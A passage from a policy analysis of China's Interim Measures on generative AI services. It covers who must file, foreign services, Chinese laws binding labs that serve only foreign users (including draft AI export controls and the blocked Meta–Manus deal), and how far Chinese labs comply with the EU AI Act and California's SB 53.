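Other areas of Chinese law suggest a test. A judicial interpretation on illegal fundraising, for instance, equates the public with unspecified persons. If the regulator took the same approach to AI, it would matter more who can sign up than whether the customer is a company. The likely results would be:

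| Service in mainland China | Do the Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| A free chatbot that anyone can open | Yes |
| An API that any developer can sign up for | Probably |
| An assistant in a bank's app for all its customers | Yes, at least to the bank |
| An office assistant on general sale to companies, for their staff | Unclear for the seller, no for the buyers |
| A model that a lab installs for one steelmaker's engineers | Probably not |

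Even where the text is unclear, a lab that supplies businesses has a commercial reason to file its model. If the model is filed, a customer that builds a public app on it can register the app with a local office instead of going through the full filing.

A supplier outside the Measures may still have duties under China's 2023 rules on synthetic media. These rules cover companies that provide technical support for synthetic media services as well as those that run them, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

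### No threshold for compute or capability

The Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. For example, a start-up in Chengdu would have to follow them if it trained a model with 500 million parameters on a trillion tokens and opened it to the public as a homework helper. Training that model would take about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the EU's lower guideline figure and far below California's threshold. A lab in Beijing that trained a model with 10^26 operations but showed it to nobody outside the company would not have to follow the Measures.

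Covering only services offered to the public makes sense if the aim is to control what the public reads and sees. Even a cheap chatbot can spread prohibited content if it has ten million users, while output seen only inside a company doesn't reach the public. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans, among other things, incitement to subversion, terrorism and obscenity. The public-service test also spares researchers from dealing with the regulator before they have a product.

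The test is much less suited to catastrophic risk. A model that can find serious flaws in other companies' software is dangerous even inside a lab, where somebody could steal or misuse it, but the Measures don't cover it there. They also give the regulator no reason to treat a public chatbot with such abilities differently from a weak one. Article 3 calls for supervision by category and grade, and Article 16 requires the authorities to draw up rules for it, so a later rule could set heavier duties for more capable models. Duan and colleagues expected authorities to use this approach to set stricter requirements for certain industries and high-risk services.

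### Article 17 and filing

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only from covered providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". The phrase comes from older Chinese internet regulation. Provisions from 2018 apply it to forums, chat rooms, blogs, short video and live streaming, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilise people to act.

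Luo and Dan call the definition broad. A general chatbot almost certainly meets it because the chatbot can discuss politics with anyone. A tool that only removes scratches from old photographs arguably does not, though its provider would still have to follow the other rules, such as those on labelling images and handling complaints. A filing therefore shows that a provider has gone through the process for a covered service, but a service without a filing may still fall under the Measures.

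Providers file through the internet regulator's office where they are based. Before launch, they have to assess the service, mainly for its content. A technical standard from February 2024 told providers to ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and required at least 90 percent of the answers to be acceptable. A model that is very good at hacking could easily pass such a test.

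After launch, the provider must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number in the app or on its product page, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Users and competitors can therefore fairly easily spot an app without either number.

### The filed services

The number of filed services has more than quadrupled since the end of 2024. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the 2024 figures are those totals minus the additions it reports for 2025.

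| Date | Filed services | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Providers completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, with 224 in September and October, so a growing share of the services Chinese users see runs on another company's filed model.

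The main Chinese labs have all filed services. ByteDance, Zhipu and MiniMax were in the first group to open chatbots to the public, at the end of August 2023, and Alibaba and Tencent followed that September. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, and DeepSeek have also filed services. These seven companies account for a tiny share of the list, which consists mostly of services from companies that are not frontier developers.

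The list probably also omits many services that should be on it. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than six times the number of filed and registered services combined. Some of those products may have broken other rules, such as those on labelling, so the figure is only a rough sign of how many services operate without a filing.

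### New rules in 2026

No 2026 rule appears to have changed whom the Interim Measures cover. In its November notice of new filings, the Cyberspace Administration of China still cited the Measures as the basis for filing and used the same test of public opinion and social mobilisation.

The main addition is a set of interim measures on companion chatbots and other services that imitate a human personality, which took effect in July 2026. Like the older Measures, the December 2025 draft of these rules applied to services for the public in China, so the rules mostly add duties to services that were already covered. The regulator handles these services through the same filing system, and one of the 133 services filed in September and October was of this kind.

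The regulator has also begun to identify filed services that run on phones. Seven appeared in a July notice, and providers filed three more in September and October. A model must be small to fit in a phone's memory, so these cases show that even a small model needs a filing if the public can use it to generate content.

A general AI law could change the scope much more. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, spoke of speeding up work on such a law, according to Merits & Tree. Until one passes, the regulator can change the scope by revising the Measures, as it did between April and July 2023. However, a threshold based on compute or capability would be clearly different from its approach so far.

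### Article 20 and services from abroad

China's generative AI rules formally cover a foreign company that offers a chatbot to people in Shanghai, because coverage under Article 2 depends on where the public is. If the service breaks Chinese rules, the remedy is "technical measures" under Article 20, which Duan and colleagues interpret as a power to block foreign websites and apps.

Chinese regulators could not easily force a company abroad to comply. Article 19 requires providers to explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, but Luo and Dan thought it was unclear how this would apply to foreign companies. They expected foreign providers to follow the content rules only if they wanted to stay in the Chinese market.

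China's internet filters block ChatGPT, and they blocked many other American services long before the Measures existed, so Article 20 gave the authorities a specific legal basis for blocking they could already do. App stores are another point of control. Luo and Dan reported in August 2023 that several generative AI apps, many of which relied on foreign services, had disappeared from Chinese stores.

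The Measures do not explicitly forbid people or companies in China from using a foreign service. RTÉ reports that some people there reach ChatGPT or Claude through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A lab that refuses Chinese users would have a good argument that it does not serve the mainland public, even if a few people get past its checks. The Measures have no equivalent of the EU's guidance on which customers an online offer targets, but this makes little practical difference because the remedy is to block the service, which is already blocked.

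The Measures matter more for Chinese companies that put a foreign model into their own products than for the model's developer. If a travel website in Hangzhou answers customers' questions with an American model, the website is a provider in mainland China and must follow the Measures. The authorities can punish it under Article 21 even if they have no power over the American lab. The February 2024 standard went further and directed providers that build on another company's model to use one that had already been filed. In practice, that ruled out the American labs' models for public services.

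Open-weight models are easier for Chinese companies to use. Luo and Dan noted that leading Chinese cloud companies were offering foreign open-source models to local developers when the Measures took effect. A developer can use such a model for research or internal work without filing anything. If it builds a public service on the model, the developer is the one the regulator can reach.

### Article 23 and foreign investment

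An American lab could set up a company in China to try to avoid the difficulties of serving the country from abroad. Article 23 requires providers to obtain any licences needed under other laws and to follow China's foreign investment rules, but sets no limits of its own on foreign investment. In 2023, Duan and colleagues found no foreign ownership limit specific to generative AI. A service could still fall under the limits for a related field, such as value-added telecommunications or online video.

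China generally caps foreign ownership of value-added telecommunications companies at 50 percent, though pilot areas have relaxed the cap for some services since 2024. It bans foreign investment in online audiovisual programme services. If an American lab wanted to run its chatbot from Shanghai and needed a telecommunications licence outside the relaxed categories, it would need a Chinese partner with at least half the shares. It would also have to pass the security assessment.

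The text of Article 23 supports only the conclusion that the regulator wanted foreign-owned providers to follow whatever investment rules exist at the time. PwC went further and took the article as a hint that foreign investment in generative AI might become a focus of future regulation.

### Why the American labs are absent

American labs have their own reasons to avoid the Chinese market. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT or its other products in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from places it does not support. Google's and Meta's chatbots are not available in mainland China either. xAI first offered Grok through the social network X, which China blocks.

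Anthropic has the most explicit policy. Its terms already barred use from China, and on 4 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that companies from restricted regions had continued to use Anthropic's services through means such as subsidiaries in other countries. It argues that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate.

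The new rule in Anthropic's contract covers any entity that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, RTÉ reported. If a Beijing group owns 60 percent of a software firm in Singapore, the firm cannot use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. The Interim Measures would not apply to that firm unless it offered a service to the public in mainland China. Anthropic's contract therefore excludes many companies that the Chinese rules do not cover.

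The policy has been hard to enforce. According to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026), Anthropic stepped up its detection after reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Such use breaks Anthropic's terms, but Claude would not be a public service in China if only the companies' own staff used it.

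A foreign developer can also sell to businesses in China without serving the public. After OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible customers there could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, on servers outside the mainland. The Measures would not have covered a Chinese manufacturer that used the models only for its own work. Whether they covered Microsoft as the seller would have depended on the meaning of "the public", which is unsettled.

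Anthropic cites national security for staying out of China, so it would probably stay out even if China unblocked its website and offered it a quick filing. For the other labs, it is harder to tell whether Chinese controls or their own policies matter more, since either alone would keep their chatbots off the mainland.

### Apple and other foreign companies

Foreign companies that sell devices in China have managed to offer AI there by using Chinese models. Apple is the best example. It launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024, but could not offer it to iPhone users in mainland China for the next two years.

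On 15 July 2026, the regulator listed Apple Intelligence among the seven filed services that run on phones, according to The Beijing News' *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). In October, Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) reported that the features could use Alibaba's models. Shanghai's internet regulator registered Apple Intelligence for tablets and laptops in November, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026). Apple planned to release the features on iPhones in December but had not announced a date for the other devices.

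Apple's case shows that a foreign-owned company can get its service onto the regulator's list, but that this can take a long time even for a company with a large Chinese business and a strong local partner. China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026) reported that phone makers were hurrying to release AI devices before the launch, so the delay had a commercial cost.

Other foreign manufacturers have chosen Chinese models. Merits & Tree reports that several of Samsung's flagship phones are due to carry a model from the Chinese company ModelBest. Elon Musk runs both Tesla and xAI, and Tesla offers xAI's Grok in its American cars. But Tesla's 2025 terms for Chinese drivers named models from ByteDance and DeepSeek for the voice assistant.

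These arrangements do not bring American labs under the Measures, because they do not use those labs' models. The regulator can reach both the model and the service in each of these cases, though how duties are divided when one company's service runs on another's model is a separate question.

### Hong Kong and Macau

The Interim Measures apply in mainland China but not in Hong Kong or Macau, which have their own legal systems. Under Article 18 of each territory's Basic Law, a national law applies there only if an annex lists it, and neither annex lists the Measures. Chinese regulations also usually treat the two territories as outside the mainland when they refer to services from abroad.

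A chatbot that serves only people in Hong Kong therefore needs no filing under the Measures, even if a Beijing company runs it. If a Hong Kong company offers a chatbot to people across the border in Shenzhen, the Measures apply, and the regulator can treat it as a service from outside the mainland and block it under Article 20. Hong Kong's government published its own voluntary guideline on generative AI in April 2025.

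American labs' own limits on access often differ from the reach of China's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have both left Hong Kong and Macau off their lists of supported places, though they serve Taiwan. In June 2026, JPMorgan removed Claude from the tools it approves for its Hong Kong staff because of licensing terms, according to a Financial Times report cited in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). The staff's location probably explains the decision, since JPMorgan is an American bank and Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership would not cover it. No Chinese rule on generative AI services required the bank to cut off staff in Hong Kong.

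## What binds a Chinese lab that serves only foreign users?

A Chinese lab that offers its products only abroad has no duties under the Interim Measures, but several other Chinese laws apply to it. Whether most of them apply depends on where the lab keeps its servers, data and researchers, so having no customers in China makes little difference. These laws protect networks, data and the state's control over technology, and contain almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

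Some Chinese AI services already serve only foreign users. MiniMax, for example, offers its companion app Talkie abroad and runs a separate app, Xingye, for users in China. The table applies the main laws to a hypothetical lab in Nanjing that sells API access only in Brazil.

| Law or rules | What makes them apply | Do they cover the Nanjing lab? | Duties on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Activity: running or using a network in China | Yes | None |
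| Data Security Law | Activity: handling data in China, or handling it abroad in a way that harms Chinese interests | Yes | None |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Data: processing personal data in China, or some processing abroad of data about people in China | Yes, if it processes users' data in Nanjing | None |
| AI ethics review measures | Activity: AI research in China that may pose ethical risks | Probably | Limited |
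| Technology export controls | Technology leaving China | Not for API access alone | None |
| Foreign investment security review | Foreign investment in a business in China | Only if a foreign investor buys in | None |

### Networks in China

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 2 applies the law to building, operating, maintaining and using networks in mainland China, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anyone who owns or manages a network, or provides services over one, must guard it against intrusion, keep logs for at least six months and have an emergency plan. The Nanjing lab has these duties for its servers in China even if every customer is in Brazil. If it moved the servers to São Paulo, the law would still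 cover its office network in Nanjing, but probably not the servers.

Article 50 of the law also forbids anyone to send electronic information that Chinese law bans from publication, and it has no exception for recipients abroad. On that wording, a lab could break the law if its chatbot, running in Nanjing, discussed a banned political subject with a user in Brazil, even though the Interim Measures would not cover the conversation. Regulators probably would not pursue a lab over answers that nobody in China reads.

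The Library of Congress notes that the amendment raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad. Article 77 previously covered only attacks on critical infrastructure. It now lets China act against anyone abroad who endangers its cybersecurity, and freeze their assets if the consequences are severe. This change could affect a lab whose overseas branch lost control of an agent that then attacked Chinese networks, but it does not affect ordinary sales to foreigners.

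A new article on AI commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and security supervision but gives companies no specific duties. Article 29 is more relevant to the dangers of advanced models because it bans supplying tools made specifically for breaking into networks. It would be hard to apply that ban to a general model that is good at hacking.

### Foreign users' data

The Data Security Law covers the handling of any recorded information in mainland China, according to a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). This includes training data and chat logs. A lab must protect its data, fix security flaws and report incidents. If it holds data that the authorities classify as "important", it must also regularly assess the risks of leaks, theft and misuse, and follow rules on sending that data abroad. The law does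 not address what a model trained on the data could do.

Article 24 gives the state more direct power over a lab's work by letting the government review any data handling that may affect national security. The government's decision is final, and a lab cannot avoid review by having only foreign customers.

The Personal Information Protection Law is less clear about whether it covers foreign users. In Creemers and Webster's (2021) translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, Article 3 covers handling "the personal information of natural persons within the borders", which could mean only people in China. Lexis China's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* translates it as processing "carried out within the territory", wherever the person lives. The second reading fits the article better, because a separate paragraph covers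 data about people in China that companies process abroad.

A Brazilian whose chats the lab processes in Nanjing therefore has rights under Chinese privacy law. The lab needs consent or another legal basis to process the chats, and the user can ask for a copy of the data. Companies normally must meet extra conditions before sending personal data out of China, but rules from March 2024 exempt data they collected abroad and only processed in China, as long as they add no personal data from within China and no important data. If the lab kept the chats in Singapore, the law would probably stop applying to them, unless staff in Nanjing opened the records.

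The same laws require network operators to give technical support to the police and national security agencies, and require organisations to cooperate when those agencies lawfully seek data. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. That duty applies to the company and its people, so moving a server abroad does not end it. There is little public evidence of how often the agencies invoke these duties with AI labs.

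Labs also need official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. The Data Security Law allows fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $735,000) for companies whose violations have serious consequences.

### Ethics review of AI research

The newest of these rules apply to research. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, ten government departments adopted them on 20 March 2026 and published them on 3 April. They took effect immediately, on a trial basis.

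China's AI ethics review rules cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. They apply regardless of where the eventual users are. Before such a project starts, its leader must submit a plan, a risk assessment and emergency measures to the lab's ethics committee or an outside review centre. The reviewers normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. They review approved projects again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or stop them.

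These measures come closest of all the laws in the table to addressing catastrophic risk. Reviewers must consider whether a system would stay reliable in extreme situations, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether the lab has plans for monitoring and emergencies. But the measures have no compute threshold and do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. In most cases the lab's own committee decides. An official Chinese safety framework issued in September 2025 does cover loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary.

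Some projects need a second review by government-organised experts. These include highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks, and models able to influence public opinion or mobilise society. A project can skip this review if it already goes through a procedure such as the generative AI filing and that procedure covers ethics. A lab with no Chinese users has no such filing, so it could face an expert review that the maker of a domestic chatbot avoids, unless officials read "public opinion" to mean opinion in China.

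### Exporting a model

Under China's technology export controls, the commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue that bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. Companies can export anything else without a licence but must register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. The catalogue has listed AI techniques for years. In 2020 the ministries added technology for personalised recommendations, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

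On 16 October 2026 the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the export controls, 23 of them related to AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Most of the 40 technologies would instead require an export licence. The public could comment until 15 November, after which the ministries are to announce the final version.

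Under the draft, foreigners could keep using a controlled model through an API, website or app, but deploying the model on servers abroad could need permission, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Nanjing lab could therefore keep selling access from its Chinese servers, but it might need a licence to copy the model to a data centre in São Paulo for faster replies. This would make leaving China harder, because moving servers and user data abroad reduces a lab's duties under the network and data laws but would make the model an export.

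Releasing a model's parameters for download also transfers technology. Some transfers have had to be registered in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), so the requirement could take effect before the catalogue was final. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics said the requirement covered exports already under way.

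On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two early cases, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. This is good evidence that the state now checks foreign releases, but since both labs passed, it is unclear what would make one fail. Xu also pointed out that export control usually does not mean an export ban.

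Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reported that concerns about "misuse and abuse" of the technology lay behind the proposal. Export controls limit who receives a technology, even when the motive is safety. They do not require a lab to test a dangerous model or fix its faults, and a lab that never exports the model does not need a licence. The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

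### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus was a test of whether a company with Chinese roots can leave Beijing's control by moving abroad. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. That summer it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It also closed the product to users in mainland China. In December Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion.

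China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would check whether the deal complied with the rules on foreign investment, technology transfer and export control, Quartz (2026) reports. Meta said the purchase was lawful. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to withdraw from it.

The one-sentence order gave no reasons. It came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, so the legal basis was probably the review measures in force since 2021. The measures cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China and let the office reverse a completed deal. Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under those measures.

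How the measures reached a Singapore company is less clear. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity. It concludes that a company based abroad is not exempt if its core technology, founders or research facilities come from China or keep ties there. That reading is plausible, but the agency published no reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell which of those ties was enough.

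Meta complied with China's order to unwind the deal. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that by June it had cut operational and data-sharing links with Manus. On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the acquisition. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that by September Manus's founders were back in control, but its future ownership was unsettled, and Tencent had been mentioned as a possible largest shareholder.

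Moving to Singapore did not end Beijing's control over who could own Manus. But the order concerned only the acquisition, and Manus still serves users abroad, so the case does not show that China can regulate everything such a company does. Meta and Manus were also unusually exposed to Chinese pressure. Meta earned more than $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, which gave it a reason to comply, and two of Manus's founders could not leave China. A company that Chinese emigrants had founded and built entirely in Singapore would have a much better chance of resisting a similar order.

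### Influence without a published order

Chinese authorities had barred the co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving China since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. Chinese law allows exit bans on national security grounds, but no published decision seems to explain this one. The ban put personal pressure on the founders a month before the agency ordered Meta to unwind the deal.

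Other evidence of pressure on lab staff is older and comes from press reports that cite unnamed sources. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. Around the same time, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. No known law required either measure for AI workers in general, but a lab with its staff and offices in China has obvious reasons to follow official advice.

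The state can also influence a lab's technical choices, though its encouragement does not always succeed. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The request concerned industrial policy, and DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training after technical problems.

State shareholdings are better documented because they appear in company records. Since 2021 a state-backed investor has owned 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint one of its three directors. The records do not show whether that director has ever influenced a product that ByteDance offers only abroad.

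## Are Chinese labs held to foreign rules in practice?

Foreign rules have had some effect on Chinese labs, though less than on their American rivals. MiniMax has appointed an EU representative and published the training-data summary that the AI Act requires. Summaries from DeepSeek and Tencent have also appeared, but no summary has turned up from Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu. California's SB 53 probably doesn't cover any of the six labs yet, because there is no public sign that any has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

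### The labs' models, revenue and presence in Europe

All six labs offer models abroad, through an API, as free downloads or both, and Californians can generally use them. The pre-training compute estimates in the table use the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Most of these models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so the calculation counts only the parameters active for each token.

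| Lab | Offered in the EU and California | Pre-training compute | Revenue in 2025, with affiliates | Representative or office in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Chatbot, API, downloads | V4-Pro: about 9.7 × 10^24 | Unpublished | None named in V4's documentation |
| Alibaba | Cloud API, downloads | Qwen3-235B: about 4.8 × 10^24; largest models undisclosed | Over $130 billion | Group companies, and data centres in Frankfurt |
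| Moonshot | Kimi chatbot, API, downloads | Kimi K2: about 3 × 10^24; K3 undisclosed | Unpublished, probably below $500 million | None publicly known |
| Zhipu | Z.ai chatbot, API, downloads | GLM-5: about 6.8 × 10^24 | Well below $500 million | None publicly known |
| MiniMax | API, consumer apps, downloads | M3: above 10^25 if it has more than 17 billion active parameters | Well below $500 million | Prighter GmbH |
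| Tencent | Cloud API, consumer products | Hy3-preview: below 10^25 unless it saw more than 79 trillion tokens | About $100 billion | Group companies, including the Finnish game maker Supercell |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is the closest case. DeepSeek (2026) reports that it has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active. *Data Story* (2026), an analysis by Kili Technology, which sells training data services, puts its training data at 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by 49 billion by 33 trillion gives 9.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations, only 3 percent below the EU's threshold for a systemic-risk model.

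That estimate covers only pre-training, but the European Commission also counts later training. DeepSeek kept improving V4-Pro after its April release. According to scores published by NVIDIA, which hosts the model, the August version scored 88 percent on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 72 percent for the April preview. That gain very likely took substantial further training, and 3 percent more compute would be enough to cross the 10^25 threshold. V4-Pro has therefore probably passed it, although the rule of thumb is too rough to confirm this when the gap is so small.

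DeepSeek's duties depend heavily on whether V4 is above the threshold. The company releases V4 under the MIT licence, a standard free and open-source licence, so below the threshold it would appear to qualify for the open-source exemption and would need neither a representative nor technical documentation for the regulator. Above the threshold, it would need both and would also have the duties of a systemic-risk provider.

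DeepSeek could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that V4 is not among the most advanced models. A US government evaluation in the spring would support this argument. V4 was the most capable Chinese model the government had tested but was about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The August version weakens the argument because it scored 83.3 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about the same.

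MiniMax's M3 may be further over the EU's threshold of 10^25. Kili Technology reports that MiniMax says it trained the model on more than 100 trillion tokens, roughly three times as many as DeepSeek used. With that much text, a model would pass the EU's threshold at 17 billion active parameters and California's 10^26 at about 170 billion. Artificial Analysis' *Hy3-preview* lists 21 billion active parameters for Tencent's model, which would have needed an unusually large amount of text to cross even the EU's threshold.

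Some of these labs could afford a training run that crosses California's threshold of 10^26 operations. MiniMax raised the ceiling on a three-year agreement with Alibaba's cloud business to $1.2 billion, according to TechNode's *MiniMax raises Alibaba Cloud spending ceiling to $1.2 billion* (2026). The ceiling averages $400 million a year, while a run of that size costs perhaps $140 million. But the agreement may also cover the computing used to serve customers, so it shows only that MiniMax could afford such a run.

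If one of the labs crossed 10^26, its group's revenue would determine its tier under SB 53. Alibaba and Tencent would be large frontier developers. MiniMax and Zhipu would fall into the lower tier, for which the act sets no civil penalties. Moonshot probably would too, unless a court decided that Alibaba controls it. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 percent of Moonshot.

DeepSeek is harder to classify because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, which makes the two companies affiliates. High-Flyer reportedly manages about $10 billion. If it charged a 1 percent annual fee and kept a fifth of a 25 percent annual return, it would earn $600 million a year, enough to put DeepSeek in the upper tier without any income from AI.

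### Who has published a training-data summary

Training-data summaries must be public, so outsiders can check this duty more easily than most others in the AI Act. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has been looking for these summaries.

On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38 of them. Only one came from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. The companies with recent models but no summary that the lab could find included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei. The lab thought that Moonshot's Kimi K3 should particularly interest the AI Office because of its reported capabilities.

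The assessment method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Assessors score each section of a summary for clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and comprehensibility. They combine the scores into two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness, each from A+ to F. The transparency grade measures how well the summary presents its information. The usefulness grade measures whether someone with a stake in the data, such as a newspaper whose articles a lab may have copied, can understand the training and act on what they learn.

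Chinese companies' record had improved by the autumn. AI Accountability Lab's later, undated list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80 summaries. Eight are from Chinese companies: four from ByteDance, two from MiniMax and one each from DeepSeek and Tencent.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | C+ | C |
| Tencent Hy3 | C+ | C |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
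| ByteDance Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The Chinese summaries are therefore mostly about the same quality as those of the big American labs. DeepSeek's is worse than most, and only two of the 64 graded summaries, those for Midjourney's models and Microsoft's Phi-4, scored lower on transparency.

The AI Office's August requests for information, some of which went to companies without summaries, may have prompted the new Chinese summaries. The timing fits, but the group may also have missed some documents in August. It said the summaries were very difficult to find and that it had discovered some by accident, including Google's and Anthropic's.

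The lists have other limits as evidence. The grades assess the information in a summary, but an assessor in Dublin cannot check whether a lab in Hangzhou used the data it lists. The group also relies on a preliminary analysis to decide which models need a summary. Its current list of 46 models with missing summaries includes no Chinese models, even though none of the 80 summaries covers Kimi K3 or any Qwen or GLM model. Older models such as Qwen3 and Kimi K2 came out before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries. A newly pre-trained model from 2026 gets no such delay, so Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu would find it hard to justify not publishing a summary for one.

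### MiniMax's paperwork

MiniMax has done the most to look like a normal EU provider. Its *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., the group's Singapore company, as the provider and Prighter GmbH as the authorised representative. It lists 1 June 2026 as the date M3 entered the EU market. The Commission expects a summary by the time a model goes on the market, but this one is dated 22 July, seven weeks later.

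The summary gives little detail. *Minimax M3* (2026), AI Accountability Lab's August evaluation, notes that it has no list of the websites MiniMax crawled and no full list of its large public datasets. The summary mentions Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but describes the crawled sites only by type, such as patent databases and government resources. It does name MiniMax's crawler, which lets website owners block it.

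MiniMax also ticked the box on the form for companies that have signed the Code of Practice, but the European Commission did not list it as a signatory in September. Both documents may be correct, because the Commission lists only companies that agree to be named and warns that new signatures may take time to appear. MiniMax may also have ticked the box by mistake. Until the Commission confirms a signature, the form is weak evidence that a Chinese frontier lab has joined the Code.

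MiniMax's motive seems commercial. Its *Terms & Policy* presents the summary as support for customers who want to deploy its models in the EU. A German software company, for example, is more likely to buy from a supplier whose compliance documents are complete.

The choice of Prighter as representative is also informative. Its founder, Mätzler, wrote that the firm had seen the AI Office's supervision first-hand while representing model providers, and concluded from the August requests that the office expects providers to have appointed a representative by now. Prighter has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells this service, but Article 54 plainly requires any non-EU provider outside the open-source exemption to appoint a representative. MiniMax may have been one of the Asian recipients of the requests, though neither it nor Prighter has publicly confirmed this.

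### Safety frameworks, notifications and SB 53 documents

Chinese labs have published much less about safety than about data. Zhipu and MiniMax joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies first made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and so promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by February 2025. Neither appears to have met that deadline. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed Chinese industry commitments in December 2024, but those are not a framework of the kind the EU Code or SB 53 describes.

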